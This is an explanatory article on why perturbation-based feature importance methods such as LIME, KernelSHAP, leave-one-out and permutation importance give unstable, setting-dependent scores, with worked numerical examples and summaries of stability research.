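# Why perturbation-based feature importance is unstable, limited in its inputs and weak on global behaviour

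## How changing an input produces importance scores

Perturbation-based feature importance is a family of techniques for explaining a machine-learning model's output. The model takes in features (the columns of a table, the patches of an image, the words or passages of a text) and returns an output, such as the probability that a patient has flu. A perturbation-based method changes or deletes some of the features, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. It uses these changes to compute a number for each feature, called its attribution. In their university lecture slides *Feature importance explanations*, Covert and Lee (2022) compare this to a doctor reading a scan. If covering part of the scan changes the diagnosis, that part mattered.

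The methods need only a model's outputs, so they work on any model, and they sometimes catch real faults. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, one of the best-known methods, in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) and tested it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism". The classifier's 94% accuracy on the posts held back for testing gave no sign of a problem, but the attributions for a single post put most of the weight on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection to either subject.

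Critics have three complaints about such scores. First, two nearly identical inputs, or two runs on the same input, can put different features on top. Second, the methods do not suit some inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves gave the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which cannot be explained by listing the patches that are present or absent. Third, scores for single predictions reveal little about the whole model. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an AI system has far too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it completely from inputs and outputs alone.

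### Removing a feature

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 existing methods, many with quite different origins, all work by simulating the absence of features. The methods differ in how they simulate absence, which output they track (a prediction, or the error on a dataset) and how they summarise the results as a score. Methods that explain single predictions all track the prediction, so Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, describe them by the other two choices alone, removal and summary.

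Removal needs a rule because most models cannot run with a blank in the input. Take a model that prices houses from floor area and number of rooms, and a house of 300 square metres with nine rooms. To take out the number of rooms, something has to go in its place:

- A fixed baseline: put in a reference value, such as zero or the average number of rooms, and run the model once.
- A draw from the data: put in the room counts of houses picked at random, run the model on each version and average the outputs. Statisticians call this the marginal distribution.
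- A draw that fits the remaining features: do the same, but pick only among houses of about 300 square metres. This is the conditional distribution.

The marginal rule sometimes produces a 300-square-metre house with one room, an off-distribution input that may be unlike anything in the model's training data. The conditional rule avoids this but requires estimating which values occur together, and Lin and colleagues describe the procedures for this as complex and error-prone. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two rules give the same answer only when the features are independent. A fixed baseline requires the least computation, but someone must still choose the baseline. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists the difficulty of setting reference values as a drawback of all methods that switch features off.

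Whichever rule applies, the result is a function v(S), which gives the model's output when the features in the set S keep their true values and the rest are replaced. Each method below turns values of v into one number per feature.

### Leave-one-out

The simplest method removes one feature at a time and scores it as the output on the full input minus the output without that feature. With d features, this takes d + 1 runs of the model. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a photograph and monitored the classifier's output to find out whether the model had located the object or was using the surroundings. The method is therefore also called occlusion.

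Leave-one-out scores can add up to more than the output they are meant to explain. For example, the model f(a, b) = 2a + b + ab returns 4 on the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), it returns 2 when only a is present, 1 when only b is present and 0 when neither is. Removing a lowers the output from 4 to 1, so a scores 3. Removing b lowers it from 4 to 2, so b scores 2. The scores add up to 5 rather than 4 because the interaction term ab contributes 1 only when both features are present, and leave-one-out counts that 1 twice, once for each feature.

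Redundant features, by contrast, get scores that are too low. If a model returns the larger of two equal features, a and b, removing either one alone doesn't change the output, so both score zero even though the output depends only on them.

### LIME

LIME removes features in random combinations, and fits a simple model to what happens. The steps are these:

1. Split the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words, or patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
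2. Sample: switch off a random selection of the parts, and repeat this many times.
3. Query: run the model on each altered input and store the output.
4. Weight: give each sample a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original input and σ is the bandwidth. A small bandwidth makes distant samples count for almost nothing.
5. Fit: find the linear model, with a limited number of non-zero coefficients, that has the smallest weighted squared error on the stored outputs.

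This linear model is the surrogate, and its coefficients are the attributions. In the original experiments, explaining one prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees used 5,000 samples and took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of an image network took about ten minutes.

The example shows how the bandwidth affects the fit. There are only four possible samples, and because of the interaction no linear model matches the outputs on all four. With a very wide bandwidth all samples count equally, and the best fit is 2.5a + 1.5b − 0.25. This gives 3.75 at the input itself, slightly below the true 4. With a very narrow bandwidth the fit approaches 3a + 2b − 1, which is exact at (1, 1) and at the two samples with one feature missing, but wrong by 1 at (0, 0). Its coefficients, 3 and 2, equal the leave-one-out scores because, as Lin and colleagues note, leave-one-out and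 Shapley values are both special cases of LIME with particular weights.

### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it contributes when features are added one at a time, taken over all possible orders. In the example, a contributes 2 if it is added first and 3 if it is added after b, so its score is 2.5. Feature b contributes 1 if it is added first and 2 if it is added after a, so its score is 1.5. The scores add up to 4, with the interaction split evenly.

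In general, for d features, the score of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The factor in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) brought this formula and LIME together under the name SHAP. They used older results in game theory to prove that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature effects, only Shapley values have three properties. First, the scores plus the model's output with every feature removed must equal the prediction. Second, a feature absent from the input must score zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination,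 its score must not fall. LIME's usual weights do not guarantee all three properties, as the 3.75 above illustrates.

The theorem specifies how to divide the output once v is given, but leaves the choice of v open. Two analysts who remove features by different rules can therefore both compute exact Shapley values for the same prediction and get different numbers. Sarpong and Commey say the choice of v is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution, and conclude more broadly that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

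There is also the matter of cost. The formula needs v for every subset of features, which for 30 features means more than a billion subsets. KernelSHAP estimates the scores from a sample. It fits a linear model as LIME does, but Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values. A subset of size |S| gets the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

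where C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The very small and very large subsets count most: with ten features, a subset of one weighs 70 times as much as a subset of five. The empty set and the full set get infinite weight, which forces the surrogate to be exact at both ends. In the example the fit must therefore give 0 at (0, 0) and 4 at (1, 1), and the coefficients that come closest to the two remaining outputs are 2.5 and 1.5. For the removed features KernelSHAP normally draws values from a background dataset, the marginal rule.

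### Permutation importance, and the difference between one prediction and many

The methods so far give local explanations, which cover one prediction, whereas permutation importance gives a global explanation, which covers the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, trace it to Leo Breiman's 2001 work on random forests. An analyst measures the model's average error on a dataset, shuffles one feature's values so that each row receives some other row's value, and measures the error again. The increase in error is the feature's importance. Fisher and colleagues prefer to divide the second error by the first, so that 1 means the model does not rely on the feature and 2 means that shuffling the feature doubles the error.

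Shuffling a column is another way to draw replacement values from the data. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) also describes a conditional version, which preserves the feature's relation to the other features.

Suppose a and b are independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and the model f = 2a + b + ab predicts the outcome perfectly. Shuffling a raises the average squared error from 0 to 3.25, and shuffling b raises it to 1.25. These increases aren't comparable with the local scores of 2.5 and 1.5 above, because they are in different units, describe a population of inputs, and depend on the true outcomes, which local scores don't use. A feature that changes predictions without making them more accurate can have large Shapley values and no permutation importance.

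| Method | How it usually removes features | How it summarises | What it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Fixed baseline (grey or zero pixels) | One difference per feature | One prediction |
| LIME | Fixed baseline for images, random draws for tables | Coefficients of a weighted linear fit | One prediction |
| KernelSHAP | Draws from background data | Shapley values, estimated by a weighted linear fit | One prediction |
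| Permutation importance | Shuffling within a column | Rise in average error | A dataset |

The word "local" can be confusing because deleting a feature is a large change to the input, yet the resulting score concerns only one prediction. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* treats the size of the change and the scope of the explanation as independent. Most global scores are averages of scores on single data points, according to *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024). But Ribeiro and colleagues cautioned that a feature that matters across the dataset may be irrelevant to a particular prediction, and vice versa.

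### How gradient methods differ

The main alternative to perturbation uses the model's gradients. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the gradient of a class score with respect to the input image, which measures how fast the score would change with a tiny change in each pixel. According to Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, this takes one or a few passes through the network, while perturbation needs at least one run per feature. Gradients also need no baseline. However, they describe only infinitesimal changes, and it is usually more natural to ask what would happen if a word were missing. In the example, the gradient at (1, 1) is 3 for a and 2 for b, the same as leave-one-out, but only because f is linear in each feature taken separately.

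Computing a gradient directly requires access to the model's weights, activations and gradients, which Casper and colleagues call white-box access. Perturbation-based methods need only black-box access, the ability to send inputs and read outputs. This matters for outside auditors of proprietary AI systems, who mostly had black-box access when Casper and colleagues surveyed the field in early 2024. However, *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (Cai and Wunder, 2023) presents a method that produces gradient-like explanations from queries alone.

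### Four things "stable" can mean

Complaints about reversing scores conflate several different problems, and inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Mishra, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations*, found that researchers use "robustness", "sensitivity" and "stability" for overlapping ideas. The problems differ in what changes while the scores should stay the same.

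In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) argued that similar inputs should receive similar explanations if the model's prediction barely changes. They found that popular methods often don't meet this standard.

**The random seed** can change importance scores even when the input, model and settings stay the same. LIME fits a new surrogate on every run, so its coefficients can change in size or even in sign, as *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) explains. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019) compares the top-ranked features over three runs on the same inputs. Gradient-based methods gave identical lists each time, while no perturbation-based method averaged more than 50% overlap. The two-feature example doesn't vary between runs, because four queries cover every subset. *Measuring Explainer Stability via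 Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) defines stability solely in terms of this run-to-run variation.

**The settings** include the number of samples, the bandwidth and the baseline. Moving the baseline in the example from (0, 0) to (1, 0) lowers the leave-one-out score of *a* from 3 to 0, because "removing" *a* now leaves it at 1. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) also counts the random seed as a setting. It seems better to treat the seed separately, because using more samples reduces the variation between runs but can't determine which baseline is right.

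If a bank retrains its model on new data and the accuracy stays the same, last year's explanations may no longer hold. Fisher and colleagues stress that two models can predict almost equally well while relying on entirely different features, and in that case their importance scores should differ.

A method can be stable in one of these senses and unstable in another. Occlusion with a fixed grey square involves no random draws, so every run on the same image returns the same scores. But when Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added faint noise to images of handwritten digits, the occlusion scores changed greatly, although the classifier's confidence barely changed.

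## Why nearly identical inputs can get opposing scores

Suppose an alarm monitors two thermometers that ought to agree, and its output is the gap between their readings: f(x1, x2) = |x1 − x2|. At one moment the readings are (1.00, 0.99). A moment later they are (0.99, 1.00). The output is 0.01 both times and neither reading has changed by more than 0.01, yet three common methods give these scores:

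| Method | Scores at (1.00, 0.99) | Scores at (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Very narrow LIME fit to the raw readings | (+1, −1) | (−1, +1) |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | (0.01, 0) | (0, 0.01) |
| Leave-one-out, zero baseline | (−0.98, −0.99) | (−0.99, −0.98) |

All these scores are exact, so random sampling plays no part in the differences.

The first row uses a version of LIME for numerical columns, which samples values close to the actual readings and fits a linear model to the readings themselves, not to switches that turn features on and off. At the first input x1 is larger, so the model being explained computes x1 − x2 for every sample close enough to that input, and the fitted slopes are +1 and −1. At the second input x2 is larger, so the model computes x2 − x1 and the slopes reverse. The two formulas meet along the line x1 = x2, where the function's slopes change abruptly. Each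 input is only about 0.007 from this line, so a "very narrow" fit is one whose samples nearly all fall within that distance of the input.

The output is 0 when both readings are missing, 1.00 when only x1 is present, 0.99 when only x2 is present and 0.01 when both are present. Adding x1 first contributes 1.00, and adding it after x2 contributes 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.01. For x2 the two contributions are 0.99 and −0.99, which average to 0. The higher reading therefore gets credit for the whole output.

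Leave-one-out gives both readings large negative scores because setting either one to zero widens the gap between them. Setting x1 to zero raises the output from 0.01 to 0.99, so x1 scores −0.98. Setting x2 to zero raises the output to 1.00, so x2 scores −0.99.

Only the LIME scores change sign. They indicate that a higher x1 would widen the gap at the first input and narrow it at the second, and both are correct for their own input. The Shapley values keep their signs but reverse their ranking, so the top feature becomes the bottom one. Leave-one-out also reverses its ranking, but its numbers change by only about 1%. Someone who reads those numbers will conclude both times that the two thermometers matter equally, while someone who gets only a sorted list will see a complete reversal. The result of a stability test therefore depends on whether it compares signs, ranks or sizes.

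The three methods also give conflicting scores for the same input. LIME measures a slope, Shapley values divide the output, and leave-one-out measures what happens if a reading falls to zero. Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which method is correct, because the answer depends on which formal properties one wants the scores to have.

A very small neural network computes this example exactly. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. The gap |x1 − x2| equals ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), so two such units are enough. The output of a large ReLU network also consists of flat pieces joined at creases, but there are far more of them. This output is continuous, but its slope changes abruptly at each crease.

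### The first systematic test

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola gave two reasons why explanations should stay roughly constant between neighbouring inputs. The first is that an explanation presented as valid around a point should hold for nearby inputs. The second is that people may want to use the simple surrogate in place of the complex model for those inputs. That would give the wrong sign in the thermometer example, where the surrogate from the first input, x1 − x2, gives −0.01 at the second input and the true output is 0.01.

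To measure the problem they used the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input that a function allows. Here the "output" is the list of attributions φ(x). Nobody expects two very different inputs to have the same explanation, so they looked only at neighbours:

L̂(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x

The double bars stand for straight-line distance, and the experiments set ε to 0.1. A value of 5 means that for some neighbour the attributions change five times as much as the input does. Between the two thermometer inputs, which lie 0.014 apart, the ratio is 1 for Shapley values and leave-one-out, and 200 for the narrow LIME fit.

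Finding the maximum is difficult because most explanation methods are not differentiable and each evaluation is slow. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new trial point based on earlier results. They allowed 200 evaluations per input, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which took longer to run. For categorical data, where a tiny change to a value is meaningless, they compared real records that were close together.

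The tests covered several kinds of model and data:

- On artificial data with two features, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier. With a two-layer neural network, their explanations varied considerably between some neighbouring points, and the two methods often contradicted each other.
- On standard tabular datasets they explained random forests with LIME and SHAP. Two almost identical records in the Boston housing data got considerably different explanations.
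- On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, they explained a logistic regression and compared pairs among about 600 test records.
- On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they compared LIME and occlusion directly with gradient-based methods. All the methods were affected, LIME most of all.
- On ImageNet photographs the search was too expensive to repeat often, so they examined only a few images. They found a barely visible change to a picture of a bull mastiff that moved the classifier's probability from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a strikingly different gradient map.

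The result for the linear classifier makes sense because a linear function has the same slope everywhere. The mastiff example shows that gradient methods have the same weakness. Still, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concluded that perturbation-based methods are more prone to instability, and called this unsurprising.

The smaller search budget for LIME doesn't undermine the comparison, because a search with fewer trials can only miss bad neighbours, which favours LIME. But the ratio depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every attribution by ten multiplies the ratio by ten, and gradients and occlusion scores come in different units. LIME's scores also vary from run to run, and dividing even a modest random difference by a tiny distance gives a large ratio. The digit results are good evidence that LIME is unstable as people normally run it, but weaker evidence about perturbation in general,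 since they come from one network and one dataset.

Later researchers have largely accepted the finding. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* leaves LIME and SHAP out of its experiments because their instability is already known. It uses neighbours that resemble real data, whereas the 2018 search used the worst point found. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, also measure the average effect of small random changes to capture typical conditions. A worst-case search shows whether a nearby input has an opposing explanation, while an average indicates how likely a user is to come across one.

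### How far the scores can move

Lin and colleagues proved that for many methods there is a limit. If features are removed by a fixed rule and the scores are a weighted sum of the resulting outputs, then

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ g(removal) × h(summary) × ‖x − x′‖

The two factors depend on the choices that define the method:

| Choice | Factor |
|---|---|
| Removal by a fixed baseline or by draws from the marginal distribution | g = L |
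| Removal by draws from the conditional distribution | g = L + 2BM |
| Summary by leave-one-out, Shapley values or Banzhaf values | h = 2√d |
| Summary by the average output when the feature is present | h = √d |

L is the model's Lipschitz constant, and d is the number of features. B is the model's largest possible output, and M measures how fast the plausible replacement values change when the remaining features change. Banzhaf values resemble Shapley values but give every subset of the other features the same weight. RISE, a method for images, uses the last summary.

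The proof for a fixed baseline starts by removing the same features from two inputs. The replacement values are identical, so the altered inputs are no further apart than the originals, and the outputs v(S) differ by at most L times the original distance. Each score is an average of outputs with the feature present minus an average of outputs without it. Each average can shift by at most L times the distance, so the score can shift by at most twice that. If all d scores shift by the maximum, the length of the list of changes is √d times the shift in one score, so the list changes by at most 2√d × L times the original distance. RISE takes only one average, so it avoids the factor of two.

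The thermometer example stays within this limit. The gap changes fastest when one reading rises and the other falls, which gives L = √2. With d = 2, the summary factor is 2√2, and multiplying it by L gives 4. The inputs are about 0.014 apart, so their attributions can differ by at most about 0.057. The actual difference is about 0.014 for both Shapley values and leave-one-out. Other pairs of positive readings come closer to the limit, but the difference in attributions divided by the distance between inputs is at most about 1.4 for Shapley values and 2.4 for leave-one-out, both below 4.

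Lin and colleagues ran a similar check on a logistic regression with four features, a model simple enough for them to compute L. They moved 50 test inputs in random directions, and the largest changes in the Shapley values stayed within the limit. When they multiplied the model's coefficients by factors from 0.05 to 2, the largest changes grew in proportion, as the theorem predicts.

However, the theorem only limits how far scores move. It doesn't prevent a reversed ranking, because a small movement is enough to swap two features that are nearly tied. Both thermometer methods with a zero baseline satisfy the theorem and still reverse the ranking. By simple geometry, two features can't change places if their scores differ by more than √2 times the limit, which is 0.08 here. The Shapley values differ by only 0.01. A small enough change to the input therefore won't displace a feature with a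 large lead, but the order of two features with close scores may mean very little.

For large models the limit is often too loose to be useful. A digit image has 784 pixels, so scoring each pixel separately gives a summary factor of 56. Grouping the pixels into 49 patches reduces the factor to 14. But L takes a lot of computation to determine for a realistic network, and it describes the steepest change anywhere, including at inputs far from any real image. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are conservative for this reason.

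*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2024) replaces the worst-case condition on the model with a probabilistic one. If the model's output changes by no more than L times the distance for most pairs of nearby inputs, then the SHAP values with a zero baseline change by no more than 2√d × L times the distance for most such pairs. The factor is the same as in Lin and colleagues' theorem, but the result still holds if the model's output changes more steeply in a few places. The proportion of pairs can differ between the model's output and the SHAP values, because removing features can create inputs on which the model behaves less smoothly.

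Neither result helps much with a random forest, because a forest is a step function. Its output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold, and then it jumps. Two inputs on either side of a threshold can be arbitrarily close, so L has no finite value. Lin and colleagues note that their assumption holds for most neural networks, but it doesn't hold for the random forests in the 2018 tabular experiments.

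Shapley values also have an advantage over leave-one-out, although both share the factor 2√d. That factor assumes only a limit on how much any single output v(S) changes. If one instead limits the total change across all the outputs (the square root of the sum of squares), the worst-case multiplier is √(d + 1) for leave-one-out and √(2/d) for Shapley values, or about 3.3 against 0.45 with ten features. Leave-one-out uses the output on the full input in every score, so an error there affects all the scores, whereas Shapley values spread their weight over every subset. Lin and colleagues proved that, by this measure, no method that averages contributions over orders of features has a smaller worst case than Shapley values.

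### Why a narrow LIME fit escapes the limit

The theorem covers LIME only when its features are on/off switches. As the bandwidth shrinks, this version approaches leave-one-out, whose scores are differences between outputs. Fitting LIME to the raw readings instead produces slopes, which are differences in output divided by distance. Near a crease, two inputs can have almost the same output but opposite slopes. The thermometer slopes change by about 2.8 between the two inputs, fifty times the limit of 0.057 for the other two methods.

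In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) analysed a version of LIME that fits raw values. It draws samples from a bell-shaped distribution centred on the input and weights them equally, so the width of the distribution replaces the bandwidth. They proved that with enough samples, the fitted slopes equal the model's gradient averaged over that distribution. This version of LIME is therefore equivalent to SmoothGrad, a gradient method that averages the gradient at many nearby points to reduce noise.

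They also proved a limit on how fast the slopes can change. It grows with the steepness of the model and in inverse proportion to the sampling width. Applying the averaged gradient to the thermometers gives the following slopes:

| Sampling width | Slopes at (1.00, 0.99) | Slopes at (0.99, 1.00) | Change in slopes ÷ change in readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | (+1.00, −1.00) | (−1.00, +1.00) | 200 |
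| 0.01 | (+0.52, −0.52) | (−0.52, +0.52) | 104 |
| 0.1 | (+0.056, −0.056) | (−0.056, +0.056) | 11 |
| 1 | (+0.0056, −0.0056) | (−0.0056, +0.0056) | 1.1 |

A wider distribution includes more samples from the other side of the crease, where the slopes are opposite and cancel those on the near side. Once the width is much larger than the distance to the crease, increasing it tenfold makes the change in scores about ten times smaller, but the signs still reverse at every width. The wide fit is also less informative, because its near-zero slopes suggest that neither reading matters, even though the output depends only on those two readings.

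A growing limit doesn't make every narrow fit unstable. In the experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, slopes became stable with fewer samples at smaller widths. A narrow fit reverses only if a crease lies between the two inputs, and in many places none does.

According to Lin and colleagues, removal-based scores are stable if the model's output changes slowly, whereas gradients are stable only if the slope itself changes slowly. That is a stronger requirement, and |x1 − x2| does not meet it. Even so, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found gradient methods more stable than removal-based ones on the digits. Both results can be right, because the theorem only limits how much scores can change. LIME for images also includes steps that the theorem leaves out. It divides each picture into patches, which may fall differently after a slight change to the pixels, and it usually keeps only a limited number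 of non-zero coefficients, so a patch that is narrowly selected for one image can drop to zero for the next.

### Training smoother models

If the model's Lipschitz constant limits how much the scores can move, a model with a smaller constant should have more stable explanations. Lin and colleagues tested this with weight decay, a common training technique that penalises large weights. Smaller weights lower an upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant, because the constant can't exceed the product of one number per layer, and each of those numbers is at most the square root of the sum of the layer's squared weights.

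Lin and colleagues trained networks on data from 4,898 white wines to predict from 11 features whether a wine's quality rating exceeds 6. They used five levels of weight decay, from none to 0.01. They shifted the feature values of each of 500 test wines in ten random directions, at each of four distances, and compared the Shapley values before and after. With 11 features there are only 2,048 subsets, so they could compute the values exactly. They repeated the test on handwritten digits, with patches of 4 × 4 pixels as features.

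More weight decay led to smaller changes in the Shapley values. This held for all three removal rules on the wine data, for both baselines on the digit data, and at every distance. The other removal-based methods, including LIME and occlusion, gave similar results.

The gain from weight decay seems to be real. Lin and colleagues found similar results when they compared the scores by correlation and by rank, neither of which depends on the scores' overall size. These checks matter because weight decay tends to flatten a model, which could make all its attributions smaller, and smaller scores have smaller differences even if their order is just as erratic. Accuracy barely changed on the wines and the digits, but strong weight decay sometimes reduced it for a larger network trained on photographs.

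Khan and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simulated dataset, drawing each point's SHAP values as an arrow. For an ordinary network, neighbouring arrows differed widely in length and direction. After they retrained the network with a penalty that keeps its Lipschitz constant low, the arrows were much better aligned.

These experiments changed the model rather than the explanation method. A developer who can still choose how to train the model can do this, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to explain a model already in use. The model's sharp changes may also be among the things the audit should uncover.

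### Is the model or the method at fault?

Khan and colleagues describe two patients with the same symptoms, similar backgrounds and the same diagnosis from a model. A clinician would expect the same factors to have produced both diagnoses. If the explanations differ, the method may be unreliable, or the model may really treat the two patients differently. In the second case, a stable explanation would hide a fault in the model.

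Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raised this problem themselves, using a hypothetical image classifier that relies partly on the object and partly on background noise, which matters in some images and not in others. They said that whether the explanation should include the noisy pixels depends on what it is for. To debug the model, a person needs to trace the output back to everything that influenced it, including noise. But if they want to understand the phenomenon the model predicts, they need the stable features, and the explanation should perhaps be even more stable than the model.

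However, their formula doesn't separate the two cases, because it searches for the neighbour with the most different explanation without any condition on the model's output. With a random forest, that neighbour may well lie across a threshold, where the prediction has changed too.

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) mainly object that the usual tests count weaknesses of the network as faults of the explanation method, because the tests treat two inputs as similar if they look similar to people or are numerically close. The network may still classify such inputs differently, and then their explanations should differ too. In one demonstration, they added faint uniform noise to copies of an image, and the classifier got about half of them wrong. With slightly more noise, it got 85% wrong.

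Kiourti and colleagues count an input x′ as similar to x only if it passes two tests:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ρ and |F(x′) − F(x)| ≤ δ

F is the network's raw score for the predicted class, before conversion to a probability, and the tester chooses the limits ρ and δ. They trained a separate image generator for each input to produce such neighbours, then measured the average change in the attributions.

Kiourti and colleagues trained a good and a bad network on each of three image collections. On the digits, for instance, the good network reached 99% accuracy and the bad one about 69%. An older measure of sensitivity ranked the explanation methods differently for the two networks. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, came last for the good network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and fourth for the bad one. The new measure ranked the methods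 in the same order for both networks, which the researchers take as evidence that it evaluates the method and not the network.

The criticism of the older tests is sound, but the evidence for the new one is weaker. A measure that isolates the method should give a constant ranking, but a constant ranking isn't necessarily right. The experiments also used a deliberately large δ, and some of the generated images had raw scores up to 5 points from the original. If the other classes' scores stay the same, a 5-point difference changes the odds by a factor of nearly 150. The experiments tested mostly gradient-based methods and didn't include LIME or SHAP, so the results don't show how much of those two methods' instability comes from the network.

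A more basic difficulty is that two inputs can have the same output and still differ in how the model responds to a change, so a test that compares only outputs will sometimes penalise an accurate explanation. In the thermometer example, the output is exactly 0.01 at both inputs, and the inputs are close together, so they count as similar even for a tiny δ. By this standard the LIME reversal is entirely the method's fault, even though the slopes are right: raising x1 widens the gap at the first input and narrows it at the second.

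One could look inside the model instead. Conti and colleagues describe a set of stability measures that divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input, in the output or in the model's internal representation. In the two-unit network that computes the gap, the units have the values (0.01, 0) at the first input and (0, 0.01) at the second. The switch from one unit to the other is visible in these values but not in the output. Seeing them requires access to the model's internals, which users of perturbation-based methods often lack.

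With Shapley values, more of the problem comes from the method. The model treats the two thermometers symmetrically, but which one ranks first depends on the baseline. If the baseline is (1, 1) instead of (0, 0), the scores become (0, 0.01) at the first input and (0.01, 0) at the second. This reverses the ranking at both inputs, although the model and the readings are the same.

It therefore makes little sense to call a model's explanations stable without naming the explanation method. Elangovan and Ting (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*. They trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and compared each network's heatmaps before and after the last stage of training. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times, so corrected mistakes couldn't account for changes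 in the heatmaps. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 had the most stable heatmaps, with an overlap of 0.78 against 0.70 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 had the most stable heatmaps, with 0.69 against 0.64 for InceptionV3. The experiment supports the general point, but it changed the model rather than the input and both methods use gradients, so it doesn't measure how LIME or SHAP behave.

Even a perfect method couldn't always be stable if people want to act on its scores. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved that, in general, no single attribution method can tell users which changes would produce a more favourable decision for every input and also change only slightly between neighbouring inputs. Their counterexamples include LIME and SHAP. In the thermometer example, narrowing the gap means lowering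 x1 at the first input and raising it at the second, so identical scores would give bad advice at one of them. Fokkema and colleagues suggest several ways around the problem, including letting a method return more than one set of scores for an input. Near the crease, an explanation could then contain both (+1, −1) and (−1, +1).

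## Why repeated runs and different settings disagree

The reversals so far came from changing the input. LIME and KernelSHAP can also give different scores for the same input and model when the random seed or the settings change. These settings include the bandwidth, the baseline and how an analyst groups a feature's values.

### A hundred runs on one tumour

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, measured how much LIME's explanations vary by chance, using a dataset of 569 breast tumours with 30 measurements each. They trained a random forest of 500 trees on 80% of the tumours to tell benign from malignant, and it classified about 95% of the rest correctly. They picked one tumour at random and ran LIME on it 100 times, with 1,000 samples per run, asking for the top five features each time. Only three features appeared in all 100 lists. The features in the other two places varied between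 runs, as did the order of the three constant features.

To measure the disagreement, they ran LIME 20 times per input and compared every pair of the resulting feature lists by the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two lists share divided by the number of distinct features across both. Identical lists score 1, and two lists of five features that share four score 4/6, or 0.67. They repeated the test on 50 tumours and on 50 intensive-care patients for whom a neural network predicted sepsis.

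| Features compared | The single tumour | Average of 50 tumours | Average of 50 sepsis patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Top 2 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Top 3 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Top 4 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Top 5 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.34 |

For the single tumour, the same two features always took the first two places, but two runs agreed on which came first only 61% of the time. That figure corresponds to one feature leading in 15 runs and the other in 5. A user who ran LIME once could not tell that the order varies.

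The second column shows that the single tumour was a worse case than most. The sepsis results are more worrying, because two runs agreed on the top feature only about half the time. The network received 25 measurements for each of 24 hours, so LIME had to choose from 600 features with the same sample size of 1,000.

Agreement between runs also depends on the model. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the forest with a support-vector machine classifier, all the runs on one tumour agreed on the top feature, but the index fell to 0.35 for the top two and 0.18 for the top five.

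### Why near-ties flip

Much of this variation comes from selecting a few features rather than from the scores themselves. LIME often selects them with LASSO, a form of regression that leaves most coefficients at zero. The procedure starts with no features and at each step adds the one that correlates most strongly with the residual, the part of the model's output that the surrogate does not yet account for. A feature whose correlation is slightly weaker than that of the last one added is therefore left out of the explanation entirely.

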